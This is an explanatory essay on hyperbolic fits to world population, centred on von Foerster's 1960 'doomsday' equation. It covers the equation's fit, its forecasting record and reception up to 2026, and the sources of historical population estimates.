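# Hyperbolic fits to world population: model selection, structural breaks and the demographic transition

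## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and the equation reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

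The year was more serious because it came from fitting a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. The hyperbola matched the population estimates then available very closely. Demographers, physicists and economists have since disagreed about whether population ever followed such a curve, and about how much its fit to past data matters. Following their arguments requires a few equations about the growth rate.

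The growth rate of a population is its proportional change per year, (1/N)(dN/dt), where N is the number of people and dN/dt is the number added per year. For the world, which has no migration in or out, this equals the birth rate minus the death rate. A lower growth rate can still add more people if the population is larger. A population of 3.5 billion growing at 2.1% a year gains about 74 million people, while a population of 8 billion growing at 1% gains 80 million. Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic models differ in how the growth rate depends on N.

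### Exponential and logistic growth

In exponential growth the rate is a constant, r, however large the population becomes:

dN/dt = rN

Dividing both sides by N and adding up over time gives ln N = ln N₀ + rt, where N₀ is the starting population and ln is the natural logarithm. Written without logarithms, this is

N = N₀e^(rt)

A population of any size growing exponentially at rate r doubles in ln 2 / r years, which is 69 years at 1% and 35 years at 2%. Exponential growth can be extremely fast, but the population remains finite at every date.

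Exponential growth is a straight line on a semi-log plot, which has a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, because ln N increases linearly with time. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) plotted United Nations estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998 this way and found a strong upward curve instead, with the growth rate increasing until about 1970.

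The usual amendment to exponential growth bends the curve the other way. The nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst argued that a growing population exhausts its resources and must slow down. His equation multiplies the constant rate by a factor that shrinks as N approaches a ceiling K, the carrying capacity:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

With r at 2% and K at 10 billion, the growth rate is 1.5% when there are 2.5 billion people, 1% at 5 billion and 0.2% at 9 billion. The solution is easiest to see in terms of the reciprocal, 1/N. Under Verhulst's equation the gap between 1/N and 1/K shrinks exponentially at rate r, so that 1/N settles at 1/K and N settles at K:

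N = K/(1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

The logistic curve is S-shaped. Its early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, because the ratio of the population N to its ceiling K is then close to zero, and it is steepest at half the ceiling. Biologists have fitted it to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. It does not fit the long history of human population, because the relative growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall, and the human rate rose for most of the past two thousand years.

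### Hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth the rate rises in proportion to the population. Twice as many people grow at twice the rate, so the number added per year goes up with the square of N:

dN/dt = N²/C

Here C is a constant measured in person-years, and the growth rate is N/C. The reciprocal again gives the solution. When N rises by a small amount, 1/N falls by that amount divided by N². Since N²/C people arrive each year, the two squares cancel, and 1/N falls by exactly 1/C every year, whatever the size of the population. A quantity that falls by the same amount each year moves along a straight line, and a falling straight line must cross zero. Call the date at which it does so t_c, the singularity date. Then

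1/N = (t_c − t)/C, or N = C/(t_c − t)

Under hyperbolic growth, 1/N falls at a constant rate, and N reaches infinity when 1/N reaches zero. Land per person is the world's land area divided by N, so it also shrinks by the same number of square metres every year until it reaches zero.

Round numbers show how the curve behaves. Suppose C is 200 billion person-years and t_c is 2026.

| Population (billions) | Year on the curve | Years left to t_c | 1/N (N in billions) | Growth rate per year |
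|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1826 | 200 | 1.000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1926 | 100 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 4 | 1976 | 50 | 0.250 | 2% |
| 8 | 2001 | 25 | 0.125 | 4% |

Johansen and Sornette give 1804, 1927 and 1974 as the years the world actually reached 1, 2 and 4 billion, so even this crude version tracks a century and a half of history fairly closely. It then predicts 8 billion far too early; the world did not reach that number until 2022.

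Each doubling in the table takes half of the remaining time. The first takes 100 years, the next 50, then 25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many would take forever. Because the doubling time keeps changing under hyperbolic growth, Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, warns against quoting a single doubling time for a population growing this way, or applying the "rule of 70", which estimates doubling time as 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The historical doubling time fell from about 700 years to 130 and then to 40 in the thousand years to 1980, according to *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

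Researchers do not take the infinite population at t_c literally. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the formula gives a negative population after t_c. Johansen and Sornette treat the singularity as a mathematical idealisation that marks the approach of a change of regime. Their interpretation requires the hyperbola to have described population growth well before that change.

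There are reasons to expect a larger population to grow faster. Exponential growth requires no contact between people: if two separate populations each grow at 1%, so does their total. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of world output over the past twelve thousand years, uses this point to explain why von Foerster's 1960 group looked beyond the exponential. On the curve in the table, an isolated continent of a billion people grows at 0.5%, and joining it to another of the same size raises the rate of both to 1%, so something useful must pass between them. The group suggested cooperation, since people can communicate and so act together against nature, whereas flies in a bottle only compete. Economists have mostly looked to inventions. Simon Kuznets observed in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries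 everybody can use. Ester Boserup argued five years later that crowding pushes farmers towards better methods, and Michael Kremer later derived hyperbolic growth from assumptions of this sort.

### The scale exponent

These arguments suggest that the growth rate rises with population. They do not show that it rises in exact proportion. A more general equation leaves the strength of the effect open:

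growth rate = s·N^B, or dN/dt = s·N^(1+B)

The constant s sets the overall pace, and B is the scale exponent. When B is 0, the growth rate r equals s at any population size, so growth is exponential. When B is 1, growth is hyperbolic and s equals 1/C. When B is 0.5, a fourfold rise in population doubles the growth rate. When B is negative, the growth rate falls as population rises.

The reciprocal method carries over. For any positive B, the quantity N^(−B) falls by sB each year along a straight line, and the solution is

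N = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

This also reaches infinity at t_c. Johansen and Sornette stress that this happens with any positive power of N in the growth rate, however small. The time left to the singularity equals 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, so the date depends heavily on B. For a population now growing at 1% a year, the singularity is 100 years away if B is 1, 1,000 years away if B is 0.1 and 10,000 years away if B is 0.01. Anyone who adopts this functional form (the type of equation, before any constants are estimated) with a positive B has already assumed a singularity, and the data can then only change its date.

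Von Foerster's group wrote the same equation in a different notation:

N = K/τ^k

Here τ is the time left until the singularity, t_c − t. Their K is a fitted constant, unrelated to the ceiling in the logistic equation. Their exponent k is 1/B. They estimated k at 0.99, which makes B about 1.01 and the curve very nearly a pure hyperbola.

Superexponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate rises over time, and it includes curves that stay finite at every date, with no singularity. Roodman gives the example of a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, whose solutions are double exponentials. The logarithm of the population grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doublings do not converge on a final date. Other equations mix exponential and hyperbolic growth. Yakovenko reverses the sign of the term that slows growth in Verhulst's equation, which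 gives dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T is a constant number of years. Growth is close to exponential while N is small and the first term dominates, and becomes hyperbolic once N is large and the second term dominates. The observation that growth sped up is therefore not enough, alone, to distinguish between several quite different equations.

### Two plots that straighten the hyperbola

On ordinary axes, a hyperbola looks like two separate episodes, a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, although one equation produces both. Nielsen blames this appearance for much of the talk about a sudden takeoff from stagnation to growth, and recommends plotting 1/N against the calendar year instead.

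On this reciprocal plot, hyperbolic growth appears as a falling straight line with slope −1/C. The line meets the horizontal axis at t_c, so one can read off the date without guessing it first. An upward bend means that growth has become slower than on the earlier hyperbola, and a downward bend means that it has become faster. Physicists have long used the method to locate phase transitions. Yakovenko wrote in 2025 that he knew of no demographic paper with such a graph, though Nielsen had drawn several ten years earlier.

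Any growing population makes 1/N fall, so the evidence for hyperbolic growth lies in how straight the plotted line is. Exponential growth gives a curve that flattens out above the axis without touching it, but over a short stretch it can look straight. If a population grows steadily at 1% a year, a tangent to the curve reaches zero a hundred years ahead, suggesting a singularity that will never come. With a B of 0.5 there is a real singularity, but the tangent puts it too early. The plot is also hard to read because of its scale. With 4 million people, a common estimate for 10,000 BCE, 1/N is two thousand times as high as it is with 8 billion, so the entire modern period lies flat along the bottom of the chart. Nielsen had to enlarge that part to show the last two thousand years.

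The other plot is the one from 1960. Taking logarithms of the equation in von Foerster's notation gives

log N = log K − k·log(t_c − t)

A graph of log N against the logarithm of the years left is therefore a straight line with slope −k. Unlike the reciprocal plot, this log-log plot works for any positive B, and its slope gives the value of B. But its horizontal axis counts backwards from t_c, so the analyst has to choose t_c before plotting any points. The choice affects recent points more than early ones. If t_c moves from 2030 to 2050, the year 1000 shifts from 1,030 to 1,050 years before t_c, which is hardly visible on a logarithmic scale, while the year 2000 shifts from 30 to 50.

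*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's technical paper, plots one series of gross world product (the total output of the world economy in a year) on three sets of axes. On ordinary axes the series looks like a hockey stick. On a semi-log plot it strays far from the best straight line, but on a log-log plot with t_c at 2047 it follows a straight line closely, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations. Roodman took 2047, which the graph could not have supplied, from a separate statistical model.

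Johansen and Sornette ran into the same difficulty with population. When they considered estimating every constant at once, they found that many different solutions fitted the data with errors that differed by a few percent at most. So they fixed t_c at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and drew a log-log plot for each. All three captured the acceleration, though the later dates fitted recent decades better and the early centuries somewhat worse. Yakovenko reports the resulting values of k as 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. When they let t_c vary freely in a slightly extended formula, they got a t_c of 2078 and a k of about 1.9, which corresponds to a B of little more than 0.5.

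Yakovenko concludes that the log-log plot is suitable for finding the exponent but poor for finding the date, t_c. The 1960 group reported estimating t_c, K and k together by least squares. Roodman finds it unclear how they could have done this in the age of the slide rule. He thinks it most likely that they chose t_c somewhat informally and then fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

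## The 1960 equation for world population and its record as a forecast

The 1960 equation began as an argument about what makes populations grow. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and in *Doomsday* they wrote of "elements" where a demographer would have written of people. An element is born, lives for a finite time and dies, so the growth rate is fertility minus mortality. In a "hypothetical paradise" with unlimited food and no predators, fertility and mortality stay constant and the population grows exponentially.

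Populations that face hazards and limited food were usually modelled with the logistic equation. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot accepted it for creatures that cannot communicate, which in game theory terms compete in a many-player game where one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. But people can form coalitions, they argued, and if these keep merging, the whole population becomes a single player against nature. A larger coalition may be more versatile, so hazards shrink and living conditions improve as numbers rise. The three cited the growth of cities and mass communication as signs that this was happening, but measured neither.

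They then made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where 1/k is the scale exponent B, and called this "a weak function of N". If B were 0.1, doubling the population would raise the growth rate by only 7%, but with their fitted value of 1.01 it doubles the rate. The fitted exponent is therefore not small, although the coalition model had assumed it would be. Smith and Moore ask students to check this assumption in a teaching module built on the paper. The near-perfect hyperbola came from the fit, not from the argument about coalitions.

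### The fit

The authors searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, dropping any that looked like copies of another. Most of the sources were reference works, including two encyclopaedias, the *World Almanac*, a 1906 *Harper's Book of Facts* and a League of Nations yearbook. The calculations left out 1958, according to an endnote that gives no reason. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, credits André de Cailleux with noticing as early as 1951 that world population fitted an equation of this form.

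The authors reported that they had found all three constants by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible:

t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50

K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11

k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation, a measure of the typical gap between the curve and the estimates, was about 7%, which is a very close fit for figures covering two thousand years. The group must have used a much lower estimate for the time of Christ than is usual today. Most modern estimates for the year 1 lie between 150 and 300 million, while the equation gives about 95 million. If the group had used 214 million, the average of the modern estimates, that point alone would have raised the deviation across all 24 points above 11%, even if every other point had lain exactly on the curve.

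The decimals in the group's estimate of 2026.87 give some support to Roodman's suspicion that they picked t_c informally. The 13th of November, von Foerster's birthday, is the 317th day of an ordinary year, or 0.87 of the way through. A least-squares estimate would land on those decimals about one time in a hundred. 2026 is also the only year within the margin of error in which 13 November falls on a Friday. According to a 1960 *New York Times* account, however, the formula gave 2026.87 and von Foerster then searched the middle of the range for a suitable day. *Science* recalled this account in a news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Both accounts are possible, so the group may have noticed the coincidence after the fit or chosen the second decimal place to match the date.

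The 1960 paper also gives two wrong figures derived from the constants. It puts the doubling time at 0.445 of the time left to the singularity, but its formula gives 0.503. It gives the constant in front of N^(1/k) as 5.5 × 10^−12, but the fitted K and k imply 4.3 × 10^−12. Neither error affects the curve, but the first has been repeated. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the doubling time in 1960 at about 30 years, which matches the printed constant of 0.445, while the equation gives 34.

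The margin of 5.5 years measures how far t_c could move, given the scatter of the estimates, if the equation were correct. It does not allow for the equation being wrong or ceasing to apply. Even if t_c were at its latest limit, in the middle of 2032, the same K and k would put 33 billion people on Earth in November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the actual number as around 8.3 billion.

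### "Squeezed to death"

The 1960 group used the curve to enter a debate about food. Optimists trusted technology to feed any number of people, while pessimists followed the economist Thomas Malthus in expecting population to outrun resources. The group sided with the optimists on the facts. Because the population estimates had stayed close to one smooth curve through several technological revolutions, the group concluded that people had always found the technology they needed, or had always produced enough people to master it. They expected this to hold for at least three more generations. DeGeurin considers the prediction correct, since the world has stayed mostly fed.

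Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot concluded that hunger would not kill the great-great-grandchildren of people alive in 1960, but that "they will be squeezed to death." Yet the equation leaves each person more than a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the singularity, using the paper's figure of 52.7 million square miles for the world's land area. Extended backwards, the equation gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single person, "Adam," 200 billion years ago, which they compared with the 24 billion years that astronomers then allowed for the age of the universe.

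They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds temperature. They cared less about the level than about how to keep it constant. For N to stay constant, fertility must equal mortality, which is 1/t_m when people live t_m years on average. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the birth rate would have to fall to that figure. In 1960 this meant cutting it by about half, to just over two children per family. The paper lists suggestions then in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and space travel without a re-entry permit. TIME magazine reported these proposals in 1960.

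Shendruk reports that the global birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level. This happened through the demographic transition, without any world authority setting out to cause it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a fair criticism of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but less fair to the paper, whose closing section is almost entirely about that possibility.

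### The equation against later counts

Data that were unavailable in 1960 now allow an out-of-sample test of the equation. The table below compares the equation's values with averages of modern estimates that Taagepera compiled. The 2020 count is instead inferred from the world's population reaching 8 billion in 2022.

| Year | Equation | Modern estimate or count | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
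| 1 | 95 million | 214 million | −55% |
| 400 | 118 million | 198 million | −40% |
| 1000 | 187 million | 281 million | −34% |
| 1500 | 362 million | 457 million | −21% |
| 1800 | 833 million | 941 million | −11% |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.64 billion | −10% |
| 1950 | 2.43 billion | 2.53 billion | −4% |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.04 billion | −8% |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.67 billion | −11% |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.44 billion | −11% |
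| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.28 billion | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.89 billion | 6.02 billion | +14% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.86 billion | +59% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | more than triple |

For more than thirty years after publication, the world had more people than the equation predicted. The prediction overtook the actual population between 1993 and 1995, depending on the count used, and the gap then grew large. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections were relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. Shendruk says the formula was right until the 1990s.

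The equation's error was zero around 1994 only because its curve crossed the actual population curve, and the two had very different slopes. Its growth rates went wrong much earlier. In the 1960s the equation implies average growth of 1.6% a year, while the population grew by 1.9%. In the 1970s both grew by 1.9%. In the 1980s the equation implies 2.4% against an actual 1.7%, and in the 1990s 3.1% against 1.3%. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since halved. The growth rate had therefore stopped rising in step with population, as the equation requires, by the middle of the 1970s. The equation did not overestimate the population until about twenty years later, because its curve had started out 8% too low and took that long to catch up.

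The hyperbola can also be compared with the simplest alternative available in 1960, which was to assume that the growth rate of the 1950s, about 1.8% a year, would continue. Starting from the 1960 population, this exponential gives 3.6 billion for 1970, 4.4 billion for 1980, 5.3 billion for 1990 and 6.3 billion for 2000. It is closer than the hyperbola to the actual population in all four years, and within 2% in the first three. By 2020 it is also too high, at 9.1 billion, but only by about 16%. The exponential has the advantage of starting from the actual 1960 population. Starting the hyperbola there too would improve its forecasts for 1970 and 1980, but it would pass the actual population around 1985 and reach 7.5 billion in 2000.

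A closer fit to the earlier population data would have made the forecast worse. Taagepera fitted the same type of equation to estimates from 400 to 1900 and found that the best curve had an exponent k of 0.70 and a singularity in 1980. This curve stays within 5% of the average estimates for fifteen centuries, apart from the years around the Black Death and a spurt in 1850, but it gives 4.2 billion for 1960, nearly 40% too many. Taagepera's explanation is that population began to deviate mildly from the hyperbolic pattern soon after 1900, so studies that included twentieth-century data captured some of the slowdown and put the singularity later, between 2005 and 2027. If so, the 1960 equation forecast population fairly well up to the 1990s partly because it was fitted to data that already deviated slightly from the pattern.

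Later refits have continued to move the date. Using figures for 1972, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner calculated that 54 years remained, which again gave 2026, as *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) recounts. A hyperbola in *Hominid evolution* (2010) agrees well with the data before 2000 and diverges around 2040. Johansen and Sornette combined population and economic data and got 2052, plus or minus ten years. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying a singularity in 2100 with k at 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. As population counts fall further below the old curve, new fits have to place the singularity later.

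### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

The 1960 paper makes one claim about forecasting that readers can check without waiting for future data. According to the paper, "simple calculations" show that Charlemagne, given the equation and "the evidence he could have had", could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. The paper does not include the calculations. If the claim were true, it would strongly support the equation, because it would mean that population had followed one curve for more than a thousand years and that people in each period could have found it.

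None of the three rulers had the evidence to estimate world population. Charlemagne's officials surveyed estates in his own empire. Elizabeth had parish registers of baptisms and burials for one small country. Napoleon's France held a national census in 1801, as did Britain, but nobody had counted the people of Africa or of most of Asia. Modern scholars reconstructed the world totals for 800 and 1600.

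Suppose each ruler had the modern figures up to his or her own day. A hyperbola is a straight line on the reciprocal plot, so the simplest method is to draw a line from an early value of 1/N through the latest one and see where it reaches zero. The table gives the results for Taagepera's averages, with lines starting first from the year 1 and then from 400, when he sees a new upward trend beginning.

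| Ruler | Latest figure | Range claimed in 1960 | Singularity, line from year 1 | Singularity, line from 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 235 million in 800 | 1727–2327 | about 8900 | about 2940 |
| Elizabeth I | 544 million in 1600 | 1917–2137 | about 2640 | about 2290 |
| Napoleon | 941 million in 1800 | 1997–2057 | about 2330 | about 2170 |

All six dates fall outside the claimed ranges. Charlemagne's is the furthest off, because population had hardly changed in eight hundred years and a nearly flat line takes a very long time to reach zero. His result also depends heavily on the early figures, which are the least reliable. If the population in the year 1 was 100 million, which is close to what the 1960 equation requires, instead of 214 million, Elizabeth's date becomes 1960 and Napoleon's 2014. Both lie inside the claimed ranges, which may be how those ranges were obtained.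 Charlemagne's becomes about 1390, more than 600 years too early.

A forecaster in 1800 would have come much closer to the date given by the 1960 equation by using only recent data. A line through the reciprocals of world population in 1750 and 1800 reaches zero in 2027. This is partly luck, since a line from 1700 to 1800 gives 2008, but it fits with what Yakovenko found in 2025 using a more elaborate equation. Data up to 1700 gave a singularity in 3130, and data from 1700 to 2000 gave 2030, with a break between the two regimes near 1693. On Yakovenko's figures, someone fitting the curve in 1700 would have missed the 1960 equation's date by about 1,100 years. The near date therefore comes from the data of the last three centuries.

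### Rival forecasts of the time

The hyperbola's main competitor among simple curves was the logistic, which by 1960 had already failed in the opposite direction by forecasting too few people. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic to the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve fitted the data closely and levelled off at about 197 million people. It forecast well for forty years, coming within 2% of the 1950 census. The post-war baby boom then pushed the population past the curve's ceiling in the late 1960s.

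In 1924 Pearl and Reed put the ceiling for world population at about 2 billion, which it reached in 1927. In 1936 Pearl and Sophia Gould raised the ceiling to about 2.6 billion, which the population passed in the early 1950s. The early part of a logistic curve contains very little information about its ceiling. Charlemagne's results suggest that the singularity date of the 1960 equation is also poorly determined by the data. Both quantities lie far beyond the last data point, and a small change in the early figures or in the period chosen can shift them a long way.

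Demographers at the United Nations projected the population by age group instead of fitting a curve to the total. They applied death rates to the number of people in each group to work out how many would survive into the next, and birth rates to the women of childbearing age to work out the number of new children. Repeating these steps carries the projection as far forward as one likes. Future birth and death rates are unknown, so the UN published several variants based on different assumptions about them. Its 1958 report gave projections of about 4.9 billion, 6.3 billion and 6.9 billion for the year 2000.

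The count in 2000 was about 6.0 billion, so the UN's middle variant was some 4% too high. The 1960 equation gave 6.9 billion, level with the UN's highest variant. One good result does not establish that the UN's method is better, and the constant-growth exponential did about as well in 2000 with far less effort. The UN's method is more useful in that forecasters can enter lower birth rates when they see rates falling. In the hyperbolic equation the growth rate depends only on N, which was still rising, so no news about births could have altered the forecast.

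### Reception from 1961 to 2026

The equation soon drew replies. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) opened an eleven-page exchange of letters in *Science* in March, which included an answer from von Foerster's group. In June the demographer Ansley Coale wrote a letter about population density and growth, and the group replied with a longer one.

One objection, repeated in the Slashdot excerpt, was that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy lasts. Doubling in nine months would require every woman and girl alive to bear twins, with no deaths. This is a sound criticism of the date, but the equation does not imply a nine-month doubling time until the spring of 2025. Growth rates set an earlier limit. Few national populations have ever grown through births alone at much more than 4% a year, and the equation passes 4% in 2002. The authors could have calculated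 in 1960 that the curve had to fail by about 2002, a quarter of a century before doomsday.

The public health expert Harold Dorn was more dismissive. *World Population Growth* (Dorn 1964), a reprint of a January 1962 article in *Science*, argued that people had gained enough control over famine and pestilence that these no longer governed population growth. Dorn thought the letters had made it unnecessary to discuss the equation at length, and he predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". His prediction did badly, because world population ran ahead of the curve for the next three decades. Until the 1990s, critics could show that the equation exaggerated only by looking at growth rates.

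Von Foerster's group replied in April 1962 under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection works out the consequences of stated assumptions, and a forecast is a projection whose assumptions the forecaster expects to hold. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is worded as a projection, since it says population will approach infinity if growth continues as it had for two thousand years. The body of the paper is harder to read as a projection. Von Foerster's group wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they were reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That 4% is relative to the full two thousand years of data, and the fitted curve doubles infinitely many times within it.

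Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the two follow-ups in *Science* that compared the equation with the actual population. James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in July 1975, when the equation gave 3.6 billion and the count was about 4 billion. Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" appeared in September 1987, and its title was accurate, with 5.0 billion people against 4.7 billion on the curve. Both used total population, the measure most favourable to the equation. By 1987 the growth rate had been falling for almost twenty years, and the population would stay above the curve for only about seven more. In 1990 Umpleby described the dispute as a scientific revolution in demography. The natural scientists emphasised people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources, which demographers' models of fertility and mortality left out. On this view,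 the demographers assumed stability where the physicists observed instability.

Several assessments of the equation appeared in the autumn of 2026, as its predicted date approached. In *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall called its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", as quoted in the Slashdot excerpt. The 1960 group had used two thousand years of data precisely to avoid being misled by recent events. But the Charlemagne test suggests that the near date came from the last three centuries, which would support Birchenall's criticism. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) defends the equation more narrowly, as the preferable description of population for about 290 years of the industrial era. That claim can be true even though the forecast failed, because it concerns only the past.

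Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, thinks the accuracy of its forecasts is beside the point. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's modelling innovation and early successes, but says he overlooks its tongue-in-cheek nature. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. According to Rocha, he wanted to show that it is hopeless to apply a fixed model to a system that adapts, and to urge people to control their numbers before the planet's limits did so. TIME gave much the same reading in 1960, reporting that von Foerster did not really believe in the date and used it to get attention.

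*Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) reports from von Foerster's papers that he and his co-authors first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, before they hit on the funnier "squeezed". Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never broke character in public. He was so firmly in character that he took a joke letter forwarded by *Science* for an attack, and he had to rewrite his withering rebuttal when he learned of the mistake at the last moment. The paper leaves open whether the peoplo-stat would involve birth control or coercion. MacEachern found a partial answer in von Foerster's correspondence. In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote that women would soon solve the problem if the law let them decide how many children to have, and von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it.

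Rocha's objection is more convincing about what von Foerster meant than about how to judge the equation. Even if the date was a joke, the 1960 paper makes several serious claims about the curve behind it, with margins of error. The equation's defenders in 1975 and 1987 thought population counts could confirm it. After the replies of 1961 and 1962, von Foerster returned to the subject in "The Numbers of Man, Past and Future", a 1966 report of the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois.

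## Where the population figures for past millennia come from

The 1960 equation puts the population of the year 1 about 55% below the average of modern estimates. That average is itself uncertain, because nobody counted the world's population in the year 1. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became widespread only in the nineteenth, according to *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021), a critique by a Yale economic historian. For most of the two thousand years that von Foerster's group fitted, the population figures are therefore reconstructions, and a curve fitted to them partly reflects the methods used to produce them.

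### Counting people who left no census

The best evidence for the world's population in year 1 comes from censuses in two empires. In 2 CE, Han Chinese officials registered nearly 60 million people. In 14 CE, the emperor Augustus reported 4.9 million Roman citizens, but historians disagree about whether that number includes women and children, and estimates of Italy's population differ by roughly a factor of two depending on the answer.

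Elsewhere compilers often decide what sort of economy a region had, assume how many people such an economy could feed per square kilometre, and multiply by the area. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) is a source for most later work, admitted that their figures for Poland before the fourteenth century rested only on general ideas about likely densities. Newberry (2023), who surveys the main datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, notes that their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE relied partly on the density of present-day gorillas.

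The other common method is to take the earliest reliable census and work backwards, which the economist Colin Clark called "jobbing back". It works well where records of births and deaths survive. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked back from the 1841 census of England and Wales to 1541, but that covers only three centuries in a very well-documented place. For Africa before the twentieth century, scholars have to guess the growth rate by analogy with other parts of the world. Small errors in the rate compound, so an error of 0.05 percentage points a year makes the population estimate wrong by a factor of about two over 1,500 years.

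No census exists for 5000 BCE, so population totals for that date are estimated from population densities, archaeological finds and backward projection. The U.S. Census Bureau's table of historical estimates lists figures from 5 million to 20 million. McEvedy and Jones jokingly admitted that they sometimes pulled their figures "out of the sky."

### The compilations and their common ancestry

The ecologist Edward Deevey published the series that reaches furthest back, starting at one million BCE, in *Scientific American* in 1960. Clark's book followed in 1967. In the 1970s the demographer John Durand graded Clark's estimates from A to D, with D for a figure that rests only on an assumed growth rate. Most received a D, and apart from those for China, none from before 1750 did better than a C. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben wrote in 1980 that he had neither the means nor the time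 to go back over the documents, so he collated the published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past.

The table gives the main world totals in millions, as the Census Bureau lists them.

| Compiler | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Year 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones (1978) | 170 | 265 | 425 |
| Biraben (1980) | 255 | 254 | 460 |
| Durand (1974) | 270–330 | 275–345 | 440–540 |
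| United Nations (1999) | 300 | 310 | 500 |
| Lowest and highest published | 170–400 | 254–345 | 425–540 |

The highest figure for the year 1 comes from an earlier United Nations study, from 1973. The ranges in the last row show the spread among a handful of writers' estimates, not margins of error, and most of those writers had read one another's work.

McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on older estimates, especially those that the historian Josiah Russell published in 1948. Angus Maddison, an economist known for his long-run estimates of national income, used their work extensively for the years before 1500. Newberry judges HYDE, a database built for the history of land use, to be essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, apart from better United Nations data for recent decades and some regional additions. Klein Goldewijk (2005), who built HYDE, names an online collection called Populstat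 and a gazetteer as important sources for regional figures, and cross-checked them against Maddison among others. Such a check cannot reveal errors that both sources took from McEvedy and Jones. Newberry could not trace the origin of the United Nations figures for dates before 1950.

Economists have also reused earlier population estimates. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, took the figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones, those for earlier dates from Deevey, and most later ones from the United Nations. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, reused Kremer's series, substituting the 1990 population for that of 2000 to keep the model's periods equal. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per person to produce a series for world output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* accepted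 DeLong's series as plausible without analysing it in depth. Because all four works share Kremer's population figures, finding the same acceleration in each is not independent evidence for it. Newer estimates have not displaced the old ones. Five of the ten compilations in a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Estimates of historical world population* date from between 1967 and 1980.

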